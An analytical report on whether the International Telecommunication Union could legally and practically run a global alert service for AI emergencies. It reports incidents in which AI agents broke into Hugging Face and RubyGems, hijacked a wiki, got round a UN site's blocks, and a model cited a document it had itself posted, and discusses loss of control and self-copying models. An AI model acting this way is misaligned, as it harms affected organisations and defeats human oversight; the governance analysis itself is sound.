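# The International Telecommunication Union as a host for global AI emergency alerts

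## What is the ITU, and what would an AI emergency alert service do?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications and digital technologies. It coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, sets technical standards for networks and helps poorer countries connect their people. It dates from 1865, when European governments set up the International Telegraph Union in Paris so that telegrams could cross borders under common rules. It later took on telephones, radio and satellites. Its members still disagree about how large a role it should have in the internet.

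The ITU also works on artificial intelligence (AI) through standards, training and a programme called AI for Good. An alert service for AI emergencies would do a different job. It would have to receive reports that an AI system was causing harm across borders, check them, and warn the people who need to act.

### How the ITU is organised

Two treaties, a Constitution and a Convention, govern the ITU. The *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* by the Internet Society (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, describes the ITU's three sectors and the General Secretariat that supports them. The Radiocommunication Sector (ITU-R) deals with radio spectrum and satellite orbits, the Telecommunication Standardization Sector (ITU-T) with technical standards, and the Telecommunication Development Sector (ITU-D) with connectivity in countries that lack it. An elected Secretary-General,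 currently Doreen Bogdan-Martin, leads the Secretariat in Geneva.

The ITU's highest authority is the Plenipotentiary Conference, a meeting of the member states held every four years. It adopts the strategic and financial plans, elects the Secretary-General, the directors of the three Sectors and the states that sit on the Council, and passes the resolutions that guide the ITU's work. It can also amend the two treaties, although the Internet Society expected no amendments in 2026. The next conference, PP-26, is due to meet in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Member states submit proposals, mostly through regional organisations, by 19 October, though the conference can accept late ones. PP-26 would be the natural place for a government to ask the ITU to take on AI alerts. The following regular conference would be in 2030.

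A Council of 48 member states governs the ITU between conferences. According to the *ITU Council 2026 Snapshot report* (ITU, 2026), the Council met from 28 April to 8 May 2026 and approved an operational plan for 2027 with five themes: spectrum and satellite orbits, international numbering, infrastructure and services, applications, and the "enabling environment". Delegates also heard about the ITU's AI activities and, more briefly, about humanitarian and emergency communications, on which PP-26 is due to receive a report.

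The ITU has 194 member states and more than 1,000 members from industry and academia. Companies and other non-state bodies can join as Sector Members, as the Internet Society has. They attend the Plenipotentiary Conference as observers, without a vote. They generally do not chair meetings and get few chances to speak in the main sessions, but they can join ad hoc meetings and talk to delegations. An AI developer could therefore belong to the ITU but have no vote on whether the ITU should receive reports about its products.

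### What counts as an AI emergency

An AI incident is any event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. An AI emergency is a much rarer event that an AI system causes or makes worse, that threatens serious harm in more than one country, and that calls for action within hours or days.

Most AI incidents do not need a warning. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, announced that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026), OpenAI does not require an incident to have caused harm or be part of a pattern before disclosing it. None of the first six cases had significant consequences. In one, a model put a document on the internet and then cited it as a source. Researchers have good reason to study such a case, but governments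 do not need an urgent alert about it.

Loss of control is at the other end of the scale. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, uses the term for when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel published its first brief after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reported the panel's conclusion that a local failure could spread across organisations and national borders. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

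Incidents in the middle of the scale are harder to classify. The Royal Society's *The United Nations' role in international AI governance*, which summarises a February 2024 workshop, says it is unclear what makes an incident "AI-specific". A driverless car crash may concern transport authorities as much as anyone who deals with AI. Cyberattacks and online misinformation happen without AI, but AI can amplify them. Workshop participants also asked whether near misses would count.

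This matters in practice because in the first hours of a cyberattack the damage is visible but the cause usually is not. An alert service limited to AI would often have to start work before it knew whether the event fell within its remit. The definition of an emergency above helps a little, since it includes events that AI only makes worse, but someone would still have to find a plausible AI connection early on.

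### The six steps of an alert

An alert runs from the first report to the last correction in six steps, and each needs something different from the organisation in charge.

(1) The organisation must be able to receive reports, so it needs an address that people know and that somebody answers at any hour. Developers are usually best placed to see what their models do, but they do not always come forward. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after third parties made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. In another case, OpenAI officials knew that the company's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said the activity did not amount to a security incident. A service that relied on developers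 alone would have missed these cases, so it would also have to take reports from victims, governments and outside researchers.

(2) The service would verify it. The developer usually holds the records of what its model did and under which instructions, while the victim holds those of what reached its own systems. Somebody has to obtain both and read them together, which takes people who understand AI models and people who understand computer intrusions. Developers may be reluctant to hand over logs that contain trade secrets or customers' data.

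(3) The service would grade the event's severity on a scale that members have agreed beforehand, so that a duty officer can do it without calling a meeting. The grade has to reflect what could happen next as well as the damage so far, since the same AI agent may be at work on other targets. An international body could have an advantage over a national one here because it could compare reports from several countries and notice that they describe one event.

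(4) Deciding to warn takes authority more than knowledge. A warning may damage a company, embarrass a government, or tip off an attacker, and a false alarm makes people slower to believe the next warning. Member states would have to agree in advance who may issue a warning and whether the country most concerned can block it.

(5) To send the warning, the organisation needs contact points in each country, which it tests and keeps up to date, and a message format that every recipient can read. The ITU works in six official languages, and a technical warning sent in only one of them will reach some officials late.

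(6) Early information is often wrong, so the organisation has to follow up with updates and corrections, tell recipients when the danger has passed, and find out afterwards what happened. This requires continued cooperation from whoever made the report, who may be less willing to help once the situation is no longer urgent and lawyers are involved.

At first glance, the ITU looks best suited of these steps to sending alerts, because nearly every government is a member. It looks least suited to verifying and grading, which require AI specialists and access to company records.

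### Notification and public warning

A warning can be a notification, which a government or company sends to other governments or an international body, or a public warning, which goes to the people at risk, for example by mobile phone or broadcast.

Officials can work with uncertainty, so a notification to them can say that the cause is unknown, and the sender can revise it an hour later without much harm. It can also be technical and confidential. A public warning has to tell a great many people what to do in a few words, and the sender cannot quietly retract it. It is also useful only if the public can do something. When an AI agent is breaking into servers, the people who can act are those who run the servers, and a text message to every phone in the country would do little except cause alarm. A public warning would be more useful for a toxic release or the failure of an emergency telephone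 line, whether or not AI was involved, because people could act on it.

Alerts to governments and warnings to the public also differ in who can issue them. National authorities decide on public warnings in their own territory, and mobile operators and broadcasters carry them under national rules. An international body would therefore normally notify governments and leave each to decide whether to warn its own people. A service could notify governments well without ever warning the public itself.

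The ITU has different kinds of experience with notification and public warning, so a good record in one would not prove much about the other. For notification, governments use ITU procedures to report harmful interference, meaning radio emissions that endanger a safety service or seriously disrupt a licensed radio service. For public warning, the ITU has published the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format for emergency warnings, as a recommendation, but national authorities write and send the warnings.

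### One case, step by step

A recent incident at the United Nations makes the steps more concrete. *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes findings that the engineer Rowan Howard-Jones published on 26 September 2026. Howard-Jones found more than 16,000 scans, made between 13 April and 19 June, for public data on UNCTADstat, the statistics site of UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD). Howard-Jones considered it highly likely that OpenAI had run the agents behind the scans.

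UNCTAD then disclosed that OpenAI had notified it of a "rogue AI model" that had targeted the site. The agency said the model had not compromised confidential information or disrupted the service, according to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N.* (2026).

Receiving a report went badly in this case. UNCTADstat rate-limited 82 of the requests, so its systems registered some unusual traffic, but staff there may not have known its source. Howard-Jones told UNCTAD's security team about one weakness in the site before publishing. The exact day OpenAI notified the agency is unclear, but it was no later than 28 September, when Arete News reported the notice. By 27 September an OpenAI spokeswoman had told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company was reviewing the findings and had "reached out" to the UN to offer a briefing. Her words suggest that the outside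 research prompted the contact, though OpenAI may have sent an earlier message. Howard-Jones published 99 days after the last scan.

Howard-Jones used traces that outsiders could see and concluded that the link was "highly likely". OpenAI could confirm it from its own records. An alert service would also have been limited to outside evidence until OpenAI cooperated.

In hindsight, the event was clearly an AI incident and well short of an emergency. It crossed borders, but it caused no serious harm and called for no action within hours. In April or May the grade would have been less certain, because nobody outside OpenAI could have known what the agents were after or whether they would stop at public data. Even then, the right decision would probably have been to notify the operators of similar sites without issuing a public warning. A record of agents getting round a website's blocks might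 also have helped others in June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face.

No such notification went out, at least in public. The news spread by blog post, newspaper, and direct contact between OpenAI and the agency. The follow-up so far has been OpenAI's offer of a briefing and UNCTAD's call for mandatory reporting.

### Who has proposed the ITU for this work

In December 2023 the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI published an interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which listed seven functions for international institutions. One was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response. The Royal Society's workshop examined this function and discussed two models for reporting, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which states report nuclear accidents, and the World Health Organization (WHO), to which they report disease outbreaks. Participants thought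 the UN had an important role but found the scope of the function unclear, and they asked for more detail on who would respond and how.

One proposal does name the ITU. It appeared in a paper in the *Kaleidoscope Academic Conference Proceedings 2024*, from a research conference that the ITU runs. The paper compares two public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC repository. It finds that three countries account for 60% of the incidents in AIAAIC. Those in AIID mostly concern systems from American companies, and its main sources are American and European newspapers. Both collections have little on critical infrastructure such as telecommunications and electricity.

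The remedy is Recommendation 8, "ITU-led inclusive AI incident reporting", under which UN organisations "such as ITU" would help countries agree on standard protocols for reporting incidents, with priority for including developing countries. Other recommendations include standards that would let AI applications report incidents automatically, rules on sharing and protecting the data, and separate databases for particular sectors.

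Common reporting protocols would help with the first step of an alert, and automatic reports could make it faster. But their purpose is to collect incidents in a database so that people can study them and prevent future ones, and that work can happen months after the event. Recommendation 8 gives the ITU no role in judging how serious an event is or deciding whether to warn anyone, and it mentions no duty officers or deadlines. A government that wanted the ITU to host an emergency service would have to draw up most of the plan itself.

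## Does the ITU have a legal mandate over AI?

A government that wanted the ITU to run an AI alert service would first have to show that the ITU has the authority to do so. An international organisation has only the powers that its member states give it, usually in a founding treaty. The ITU's present Constitution, adopted in 1992, does not mention AI, so any mandate over AI has to come from the Constitution's provisions on telecommunications or from later decisions by the ITU's members.

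### Telecommunications and the safety of life

Article 1 of the ITU Constitution lists the organisation's purposes. The broadest is cooperation among member states to improve and rationally use "telecommunications of all kinds". Others include technical help for developing countries and wider access to new technologies. The article also lists tasks that serve these purposes. One, which concerns emergencies, is to promote measures for "ensuring the safety of life through the cooperation of telecommunication services".

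The clause on safety of life is narrower than it looks. The ITU promotes measures for others to adopt, and those measures must protect life through cooperation between telecommunication services, as when a coast station in one country picks up a distress call from another country's ship. If the clause covered every threat to life that somebody could report by telephone, the ITU would be responsible for fires and road accidents.

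The annex to the Constitution defines telecommunication as sending or receiving text, pictures, sound, signals or "intelligence of any nature" over cables, radio waves, light or any other electromagnetic means. "Intelligence" here has its older meaning of news or information, so the word does not give the ITU a mandate over AI. The definition covers nearly all internet traffic. But because it is limited to sending and receiving, it includes the data a program exchanges with other computers and not the running of the program itself.

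Article 40 obliges international telecommunication services to give absolute priority to messages about the safety of life and to very urgent epidemiological messages from the World Health Organization. The WHO decides when an epidemic calls for such a message, and the networks carry it. A warning about AI would already have this priority if lives depended on it, whoever wrote it. A warning that AI agents were emptying bank accounts would not qualify, but Article 41 gives messages from heads of state and ministers a weaker priority if they ask for it.

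The Constitution also contains a duty to notify. Article 35 allows any state to suspend its international telecommunication service, in whole or in part, provided that it immediately informs the other members through the Secretary-General. A government that cut its links abroad to contain a runaway AI agent would therefore have to tell the ITU, though it would not have to explain why, and the ITU would have to pass the message on.

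### Which AI emergencies qualify

The case for an ITU mandate is strongest for attacks carried over networks. If AI agents disabled mobile networks in several countries, or took over the systems that manage a submarine cable, they would be damaging telecommunications themselves. Article 38 of the ITU Constitution already commits member states to safeguard the channels and installations within their jurisdiction, and it would be hard to argue that the ITU had no mandate to receive reports of such an attack.

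The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case. The agents reached their target over the internet, but the target was a company's computer systems. If using a network were enough to give the ITU a mandate, nearly every online fraud would fall under it. Members have accepted that the ITU has some role in cybersecurity. The ITU's *World Telecommunication Development Conference 2025 (WTDC-25) Final Report* includes a resolution on mechanisms for enhancing cooperation on cybersecurity, including the fight against spam. But helping countries cooperate is a much smaller role than investigating an intrusion.

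An AI model acting on its own could fall inside or outside the ITU's mandate. To copy itself to servers in other countries, the model would have to use telecommunications, and network operators might be able to see or block the traffic. A model that corrupted a chemical plant's control software from a computer inside the plant might never send a signal across the border, even if the resulting toxic cloud crossed it. In both cases the developer has lost control of its model, and the ITU Constitution does not task the ITU with finding out how.

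AI help with making a biological weapon is the AI emergency furthest from the ITU's field. If a chatbot gave someone the missing steps for making a pathogen, the conversation would meet the treaty definition of telecommunication. So would a phone call to plan a burglary, but that does not make the ITU responsible for burglary. The danger lies in the disease, which is the WHO's concern.

A warning about any AI emergency, including a biological one, would itself be a telecommunication, so the ITU has a sound basis for helping to send it. The ITU has a sound basis for verifying a report or grading its severity only when the emergency threatens telecommunication networks.

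### What the AI resolutions instruct

Members can direct the ITU's work by resolution without changing the treaty. A resolution can give instructions to the ITU's officials and study groups, but it normally only invites member states and companies to act. Four decisions since 2022 deal with AI.

The ITU's main resolution on AI is Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), which the Plenipotentiary Conference adopted in Bucharest. It says the ITU should, "within its mandate and core competencies", continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies) and foster networks on which others can deploy AI. The conference told the Secretary-General to concentrate on networks that support AI and on AI that makes networks more efficient. It also told her to work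 with other UN agencies on AI for sustainable development, encourage the sharing of information and advice, and report to the Council every year. The text refers to "opportunities and challenges" but does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "incident".

The ITU's World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, which sets the programme of the standards sector, adopted Resolution 101 in New Delhi (ITU, 2024). The assembly told the study groups to keep working on the use of AI in telecommunications, including reliability and security, and to update their AI recommendations as the technology changes. It told the sector's director to help members share information about this work and to give developing countries technical guidance. The preamble mentions trustworthiness, but the resolution does not give anyone the task of collecting reports of failures.

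Some members have wanted the standards sector to address AI safety explicitly. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity lists a common proposal, *New Res (AI)*, for a resolution on AI "safety and trustworthiness". A Chinese official leads on it, with help from colleagues in India, Malaysia and Iran. The proposed resolution's title limits it to telecommunications and ICTs, so even these governments did not propose that the ITU deal with AI safety in general.

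The 2025 development conference in Baku adopted Resolution 91, Egypt's proposal on AI in telecommunication development. According to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*, negotiations took more than ten days and twelve formal sessions, and Egypt had to answer concerns from regional groups and individual countries. The resolution directs the development sector to provide technical assistance and training, especially to developing countries. A resolution of this kind directs the sector's work and does not oblige governments to report anything, although MEA Tech Watch calls it a "binding recommendation". Access Partnership, a consultancy, summarised it as a call to harness AI for human development. Neither account mentions incident reports or alerts.

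PP-26 closed in Doha on 27 November 2026. According to IT-Online, the member states agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international standards and help developing countries build the necessary skills. They also agreed to support emergency and disaster systems "for all hazards". A government in favour of AI alerts could cite that phrase, although in IT-Online's summary it appears alongside the connectivity needs of humanitarian workers in disaster areas.

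The exact wording of the AI decision matters here, but the public cannot yet check it. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported on 28 November that the ITU had posted the provisional Final Acts, the collected decisions of the conference, but had restricted access to authorised users. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed them. The ITU's public summary of the AI priorities contains nothing about receiving or issuing alerts. The ITU might leave a minor instruction out of a closing announcement, but omitting a new emergency service would be odd.

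None of the four decisions is known to create an alert duty. In March 2026, before PP-26, the Secretary-General reported on the ITU's AI work under the Bucharest, New Delhi and Baku resolutions. The *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) covers more than 100 AI activities. The ITU coordinates a group on using AI in early warning systems, and an AI tool maps the places that mobile alerts cannot reach. These projects use AI to improve warnings of dangers other than AI. The report describes no channel through which a government could warn of a danger from AI.

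### The World Health Organization's nuclear question

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has decided one similar case about how far an agency can go beyond its usual work. In 1993 the WHO's assembly asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, given the effects on health and the environment. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court found, by 11 votes to 3, that it could not give the opinion it had been asked for.

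Under the UN Charter, a specialised agency must meet three conditions to obtain an opinion. The General Assembly must have authorised it to ask, the question must be a legal one, and the question must arise within the scope of the agency's activities. The WHO met the first two conditions but not the third. The judges accepted that its question was legal even though it was also political, and they treated the motives behind it as irrelevant.

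To decide what an agency's activities are, the Court started with the agency's constitution, which it read as a treaty under the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation. Because such a treaty also creates a new body with some independence, the judges gave weight to the organisation's nature and purposes, what it needs to work effectively, and its own practice. The WHO's functions allowed it to prepare for and deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons. Those effects would be the same whether or not using the weapons was lawful, so the judges concluded that the question of lawfulness fell outside the WHO's activities.

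The Court called the underlying rule the principle of speciality. States have general powers, whereas an international organisation has only those that serve the purposes its members gave it. The Court added that the specialised agencies form one system with the UN and that each has its own sector, so an agency should not extend its work into another's. The WHO's assembly had followed the correct procedures in its vote, but the Court held that this could not make up for a lack of power, and that one resolution adopted over opposition did not amount to an established practice.

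The opinion is a useful guide for AI alerts but not an exact precedent, because it concerned a request for legal advice and an alert service would be practical work. The part about health effects may help the ITU. By the same reasoning, the ITU could prepare for and deal with an AI emergency's effects on telecommunications, whoever was at fault and whatever had gone wrong inside the model.

### The arguments over AI alerts

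A lawyer arguing for the ITU would start by pointing out that sending an urgent warning to many countries at once is plainly telecommunication, which the treaty defines broadly. Protecting life is also one of the few aims in Article 1 that are not about engineering. In addition, the Plenipotentiary Conference may "deal with such other telecommunication questions as may be necessary".

The lawyer could also cite practice, which the Court considers too. The Constitution refers to telecommunications, but members' resolutions now routinely refer to "telecommunications/ICTs", which widened the field without an amendment. Members have since accepted a large AI programme, and when the Secretary-General reported on it in 2025, the ITU Council simply noted the report. The ITU also belongs to the joint secretariat of two processes that the General Assembly established, the scientific panel on AI and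 a global dialogue on AI governance, neither of which is confined to telecommunications.

A lawyer arguing against a mandate would answer that carrying a message is a different job from deciding its content, just as postal services deliver court summonses without judging cases. The members' practice can also count against the ITU, because Resolution 214 and Resolution 101 tie nearly every AI task to telecommunications, although the members had several chances to give the ITU responsibility for AI in general. Helping to run a panel's secretariat gives the ITU no power to act on the panel's findings. A general alert service would also reach into the work of the WHO and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the Court's idea of separate sectors was meant to prevent.

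The dispute then depends on implied powers, which a treaty does not mention but an organisation needs to do its job. The Court recognised them in 1949, after the killing of a UN mediator in Jerusalem. The UN Charter did not provide for the organisation to claim compensation for harm to its staff, but the judges held that the UN could not protect people it sent into danger without that power. An implied power must be necessary, not just useful, for duties the organisation already has. In 1996 the Court applied the same test to the WHO's question and refused to imply the power.

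The test gives different results for different steps of an alert service. The ITU hardly needs an implied power to pass on a warning that a government has written. A power to receive reports of AI attacks on networks would probably pass the test, since the ITU cannot promote the safety of telecommunications if nobody tells it when networks are under attack. A power to judge whether a model has escaped its developer's control is much harder to justify as necessary, because the ITU has coordinated networks since 1865 without examining software for this purpose.

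The two sides are closer than they seem, because the ITU need not assess every emergency itself. Article 50 encourages it to cooperate with organisations that have related interests, and the Plenipotentiary Conference can conclude agreements with them. The WHO could assess a biological threat and the IAEA a nuclear one, and the ITU could send the result to governments. The UN has no agency for AI, so the ITU would have no such partner for a general failure of an AI model, the case in which its own powers are weakest.

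A court might never rule on whether the ITU has a mandate over AI. If members disagree about what the Constitution means, Article 56 lets them negotiate, choose another method or go to arbitration. A government that thought the ITU had gone too far would be more likely to oppose the budget or stop sending reports than to bring a formal dispute. A majority of members could set up an alert service by resolution, but they could not make unwilling governments use it.

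### AI rules in the telecommunication regulations

Members could also create binding duties through the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs), a treaty on international telecommunication services that ranks below the ITU Constitution. ITU members last revised the treaty in 2012 and have argued since then over whether to revise it again. The ITU Council set up an expert group to review it, and AI has come up in the group's discussions.

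In October 2025, Hill's *Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asked the group to support binding rules on AI in international telecommunications. Hill, who was not writing for a member state, had submitted draft wording to an earlier meeting to replace a paragraph of Article 3 of the 2012 text. Under that wording, governments would "endeavour" to ensure that AI systems used for the international network are transparent, people should be able to tell when AI has produced something, and developers should disclose training data and model architectures.

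Hill made the other two duties firmer. Governments would have to ensure that the builders of these systems are accountable for what they produce, and that no AI system has full autonomous control of critical infrastructure used for the network. To show wider support, Hill cited the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, in which more than 300 prominent figures urged governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. One example was a ban on systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them.

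The proposal has not led to any rule. The expert group, which had Hill's paper before it when it met in January 2026, can only advise, and the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs) have not changed. At the ITU's 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference (PP-26), delegates disagreed over whether to negotiate on the ITRs at all, and CircleID found nothing in the ITU's closing announcement about how they had settled the question.

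Even if members had accepted all of Hill's rules, they would not have created an alert service. The rules concern how companies build AI systems and how operators use them, and they apply only to AI in the international network. They would not require a government that discovered a breach to tell anyone. The last rule could reduce the chance of an emergency in which an AI system running a network does something that no person can stop in time.

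A reporting duty could instead go in the ITRs. Article 54 of the Constitution would make it easier to extend to more states than an amendment. A revision of the ITRs binds the states that consent to it, and it applies provisionally to any state that signed it without objecting. If that state then stays silent for 36 months after the revision enters into force, the ITU counts it as having agreed. The regulations remain subject to the Constitution, however, so a duty to report AI emergencies with no link to telecommunications would meet the same objection.

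### Amending the Constitution

The surest way to give the ITU a mandate over AI emergencies is to write one into its Constitution. Any member state can propose an amendment, but the proposal must reach the Secretary-General at least eight months before a Plenipotentiary Conference opens, and the Secretary-General must publish it at least six months before. For PP-26 the deadline was 9 March 2026. OpenAI's agents began scanning the UNCTAD site in April and broke into Hugging Face in July, too late for governments to propose an amendment in response. Governments can still change any amendment filed by the deadline, up to and during the conference.

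At the conference, more than half of the accredited delegations must be present to consider an amendment. It passes only if two-thirds of all accredited delegations with the right to vote support it, so abstaining or leaving early has the same effect as voting against. If all 179 states at PP-26 had been able to vote, an amendment would have needed 120 votes.

Once adopted, the amendment would apply only between states that have ratified it, starting on a date set by the conference. In many countries, ratification requires a vote in parliament. A state must ratify all the amendments from one conference or none of them, so a government that wanted AI alerts might also have to accept changes it disliked. Until every member ratified, only some would have a duty to report AI emergencies. This gap would matter most if the developer's home country had not ratified.

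The ITU's members last amended its Constitution in 2010. Their next opportunity will be the 2030 conference, unless two-thirds of them agree to call an extraordinary one. A proposal for the 2030 conference will have to be ready at least eight months before it opens.

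## How fast can the ITU act, and on whose authority?

The ITU's governing bodies meet at intervals of months or years, which is too slow for an AI emergency. The secretariat in Geneva would therefore have to send the warning, using authority that member states had already given it and the staff it had on duty.

### The decision calendar

The Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest body, could give it a new task but will not hold another regular meeting until 2030. The ITU's standards, development and radio conferences also meet about every four years. The Council holds one regular session a year. The 2026 session ended on 8 May, apart from a final meeting on 7 November, two days before the 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference opened.

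The Council can meet at other times if it has to. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, reported one such case in *ITU Council Holds Extraordinary Session* (2026). The Council's chair, Bosun Tijani of Nigeria, convened the session on 25 August 2026 at the Secretary-General's request, to discuss whether PP-26 could go ahead in Doha given the security situation in the region. Councillors had discussed the problem in the spring, and the secretariat had promised them an assessment in early July, four months before the conference. They met about seven weeks after that. This left enough time to move a conference, but a warning about an AI system could not wait that long.

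The Council allowed more time to deal with actual damage to networks. At its spring session, it adopted a resolution on attacks on civilian telecommunications in Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. According to the ITU, the secretariat was to report on the impact, with a damage assessment, in time for the November meeting, six months after the session closed. A careful damage report may well take months, and it belongs to the follow-up after an alert, once the urgent decisions have been made.

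Agreement can be slow even on the ITU's own business. In January 2026 a working group failed to agree on a draft strategic and financial plan for 2028–2031. According to the RCC, one dispute was over whether to narrow the strategy to the ITU's technical mandate. The Council, facing a fixed deadline at PP-26, endorsed a revised draft of the strategic plan at its spring session. A proposal for AI alerts would reopen the argument over the ITU's mandate without a deadline to force a compromise.

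An alert service would also need agreed standards, at least a message format and a severity scale. In the ITU's standards sector, companies and governments draft standards in study groups, which usually meet once or twice a year, with smaller expert meetings in between. Drafting often takes a year or more. Approval then follows one of two routes, depending on the subject.

Most technical standards go through the alternative approval process. Once a study group agrees that a draft is ready, the ITU posts it online for a four-week "last call". If nobody raises a substantive objection, the draft becomes a recommendation. If somebody does, experts revise the draft, and the ITU either opens a further three-week review or returns it to the study group. The process typically takes about two months but can take as little as five weeks.

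Standards with policy or regulatory implications go through the traditional approval process. The ITU consults member states for at least three months, and the study group then decides at its next meeting, where one state's opposition can block approval. The process usually takes around nine months.

A message format for AI alerts could probably take the faster route, but a severity scale probably could not. A high grade would put pressure on governments to act and could damage a company, so at least one member would probably treat the scale as a policy matter. A government in a hurry would therefore do better to ask the Council for a limited service than to wait for 2030. If the Council agreed in the spring of 2027 and a study group started work that year, having a service running by the end of 2028 would be quick for the ITU.

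### What the Secretary-General can decide alone

Once an alert service existed, members would want one person who could act for it at short notice, and the obvious candidate is the Secretary-General. Article 11 of the ITU Constitution makes her the organisation's legal representative and responsible to the Council for its administration and finances. Under the ITU Convention, she also manages its staff and other resources. These powers are those of a chief executive and do not include declaring an emergency.

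The Secretary-General shares management with the Coordination Committee, which APT's *Functioning of the Coordination Committee* describes as "an internal management team". She chairs it, and the other members are her deputy and the directors of the three Bureaux, the offices that serve the ITU's three sectors. She must convene it at least once a month, and two members can ask for an extra meeting. The five members work in the same city, so they could meet, or at least talk, within an hour.

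Article 6 of the ITU Convention contains the closest thing the organization has to an emergency power. The Coordination Committee, chaired by the Secretary-General, should try to reach its conclusions unanimously. If a majority does not support her, she may in exceptional circumstances decide on her own responsibility, provided she judges that the matter "is urgent and cannot await the next session of the Council". She must then promptly send the Council's members a written report with her reasons and any written views from the rest of the committee. Important matters that are not urgent go to the next Council session.

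This rule is attractive for an alert service because one official can decide at night and governments can review the decision afterwards. But it only settles who decides when the committee's five officials disagree, and doesn't add to the matters they may decide. Under Article 26 of the ITU Constitution, the committee advises on administration, finance, information systems, technical cooperation, external relations and public information. A warning would have to count as external relations or public information.

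This is probably enough for some warnings. The Secretary-General could tell members that operators in several countries had reported an attack on their networks, and pass on those operators' technical advice. She could also forward a government's statement that a particular company's AI agents were responsible, as long as she attributed it to that government.

The Secretary-General is much less likely to have the power to name a state or company on the ITU's own authority. She would need a finding about the cause, and nothing in the ITU's treaties gives her the task of making one for AI systems. Urgency does not give her that power, just as a properly conducted vote did not give the WHO the power it lacked in its nuclear case.

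Recent practice also suggests caution about naming a culprit. After a full session of 48 governments, the ITU published a summary of the resolution on attacks that caused damage in Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The summary lists the four countries but does not identify the attackers. A Secretary-General who named a culprit overnight would be going further than that.

The WHO's members dealt with a similar problem through the International Health Regulations of 2005, which allow the Director-General to declare a public health emergency of international concern after taking advice from an expert committee. In certain cases, the regulations also allow the WHO to share information about an outbreak with other governments without the affected state's agreement. ITU members could adopt similar rules, but the Secretary-General cannot derive these powers from a rule about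 urgent committee business.

A company that thought the ITU had wrongly accused it would find it hard to sue, because UN agencies generally have immunity from national courts. It could complain to its government instead. Alexander (2026), a former US official who handled internet policy, reports in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* that the United States and China both won Council seats in Doha and that the Council "holds the agency's purse strings". Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the Secretary-General, is American and starts her second term on 15 January 2027. ITU officials are not allowed to take instructions from any government, but if she named a Chinese company, or declined to name an American one, some members would attribute the decision to her nationality.

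Confidentiality could also be a problem. The committee must make a report of its proceedings available to member states, and according to the APT paper, members tightened this requirement in 2002 and 2006 to make the committee more open. That openness is sensible for decisions about budgets and staff, but a developer would want to know what the report would contain before handing over logs for the committee to discuss. An alert service would need its own rules on confidential material.

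### Passing on a notice

The ITU already has a duty to relay one kind of urgent news between governments. When a state gives notice under Article 35 that it has suspended services, the ITRs require the Secretary-General to tell all the other states immediately, by "the most appropriate means of communication". The state must also report when service returns to normal.

The duty covers sending an alert and following up on it. The rules don't specify the form of the message, so the secretariat could use email. The Secretary-General has to make sure the notice reaches everybody, but does not have to verify it, grade it or judge whether the government was right to cut the service.

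Article 35 requires governments to notify "immediately", but notices seem to be rare, although governments cut internet access many times a year. This is probably partly because a government that stops mobile data in one province, or blocks a few social networks, can argue that its international service never stopped. Other governments may prefer not to report, and the ITU cannot penalise them. A similar duty for AI emergencies could also produce few notices.

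A state that has cut every link abroad still needs a way to send its notice, perhaps through its diplomatic mission in Geneva, and someone at the ITU has to read it when it arrives. The ITU publishes routine notices, such as changes to telephone numbering, in an Operational Bulletin twice a month, which is too slow for an attack in progress.

Even so, Article 35 is a useful model for the simplest form of AI alert. A government would write and sign the warning and take responsibility for its content, and the Secretary-General would forward it to every member the same day.

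A pure relay would have to forward unreliable alerts as quickly as reliable ones. A government could accuse a rival's leading AI company on thin evidence, and a secretariat with no power to judge the accusation would have to send it to 193 other states. Members could limit the damage by requiring each notice to state the sender's evidence and by having the ITU forward the accused state's reply just as quickly. They could also restrict notices to official contact points until that reply arrived. These rules would not verify the original claim, but they would help officials judge how much weight to give it.

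### A faster response in 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the ITU acted faster than its regular meeting schedule would suggest. The WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Twelve days later, on 23 March, the ITU opened the Global Network Resiliency Platform, a website where regulators and operators could share what they were doing to keep networks running while much of the world worked and studied from home. On 20 April, the ITU and the WHO announced that they were working with telecommunication companies to text health messages to people without internet access.

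The secretariat did not need a new treaty or a Council session for any of this. Regulators and operators knew what measures they had taken, and the WHO supplied the health advice. The ITU hosted this information and helped distribute it. It did not have to decide who was at fault or how dangerous the virus was, because the WHO had already assessed the danger.

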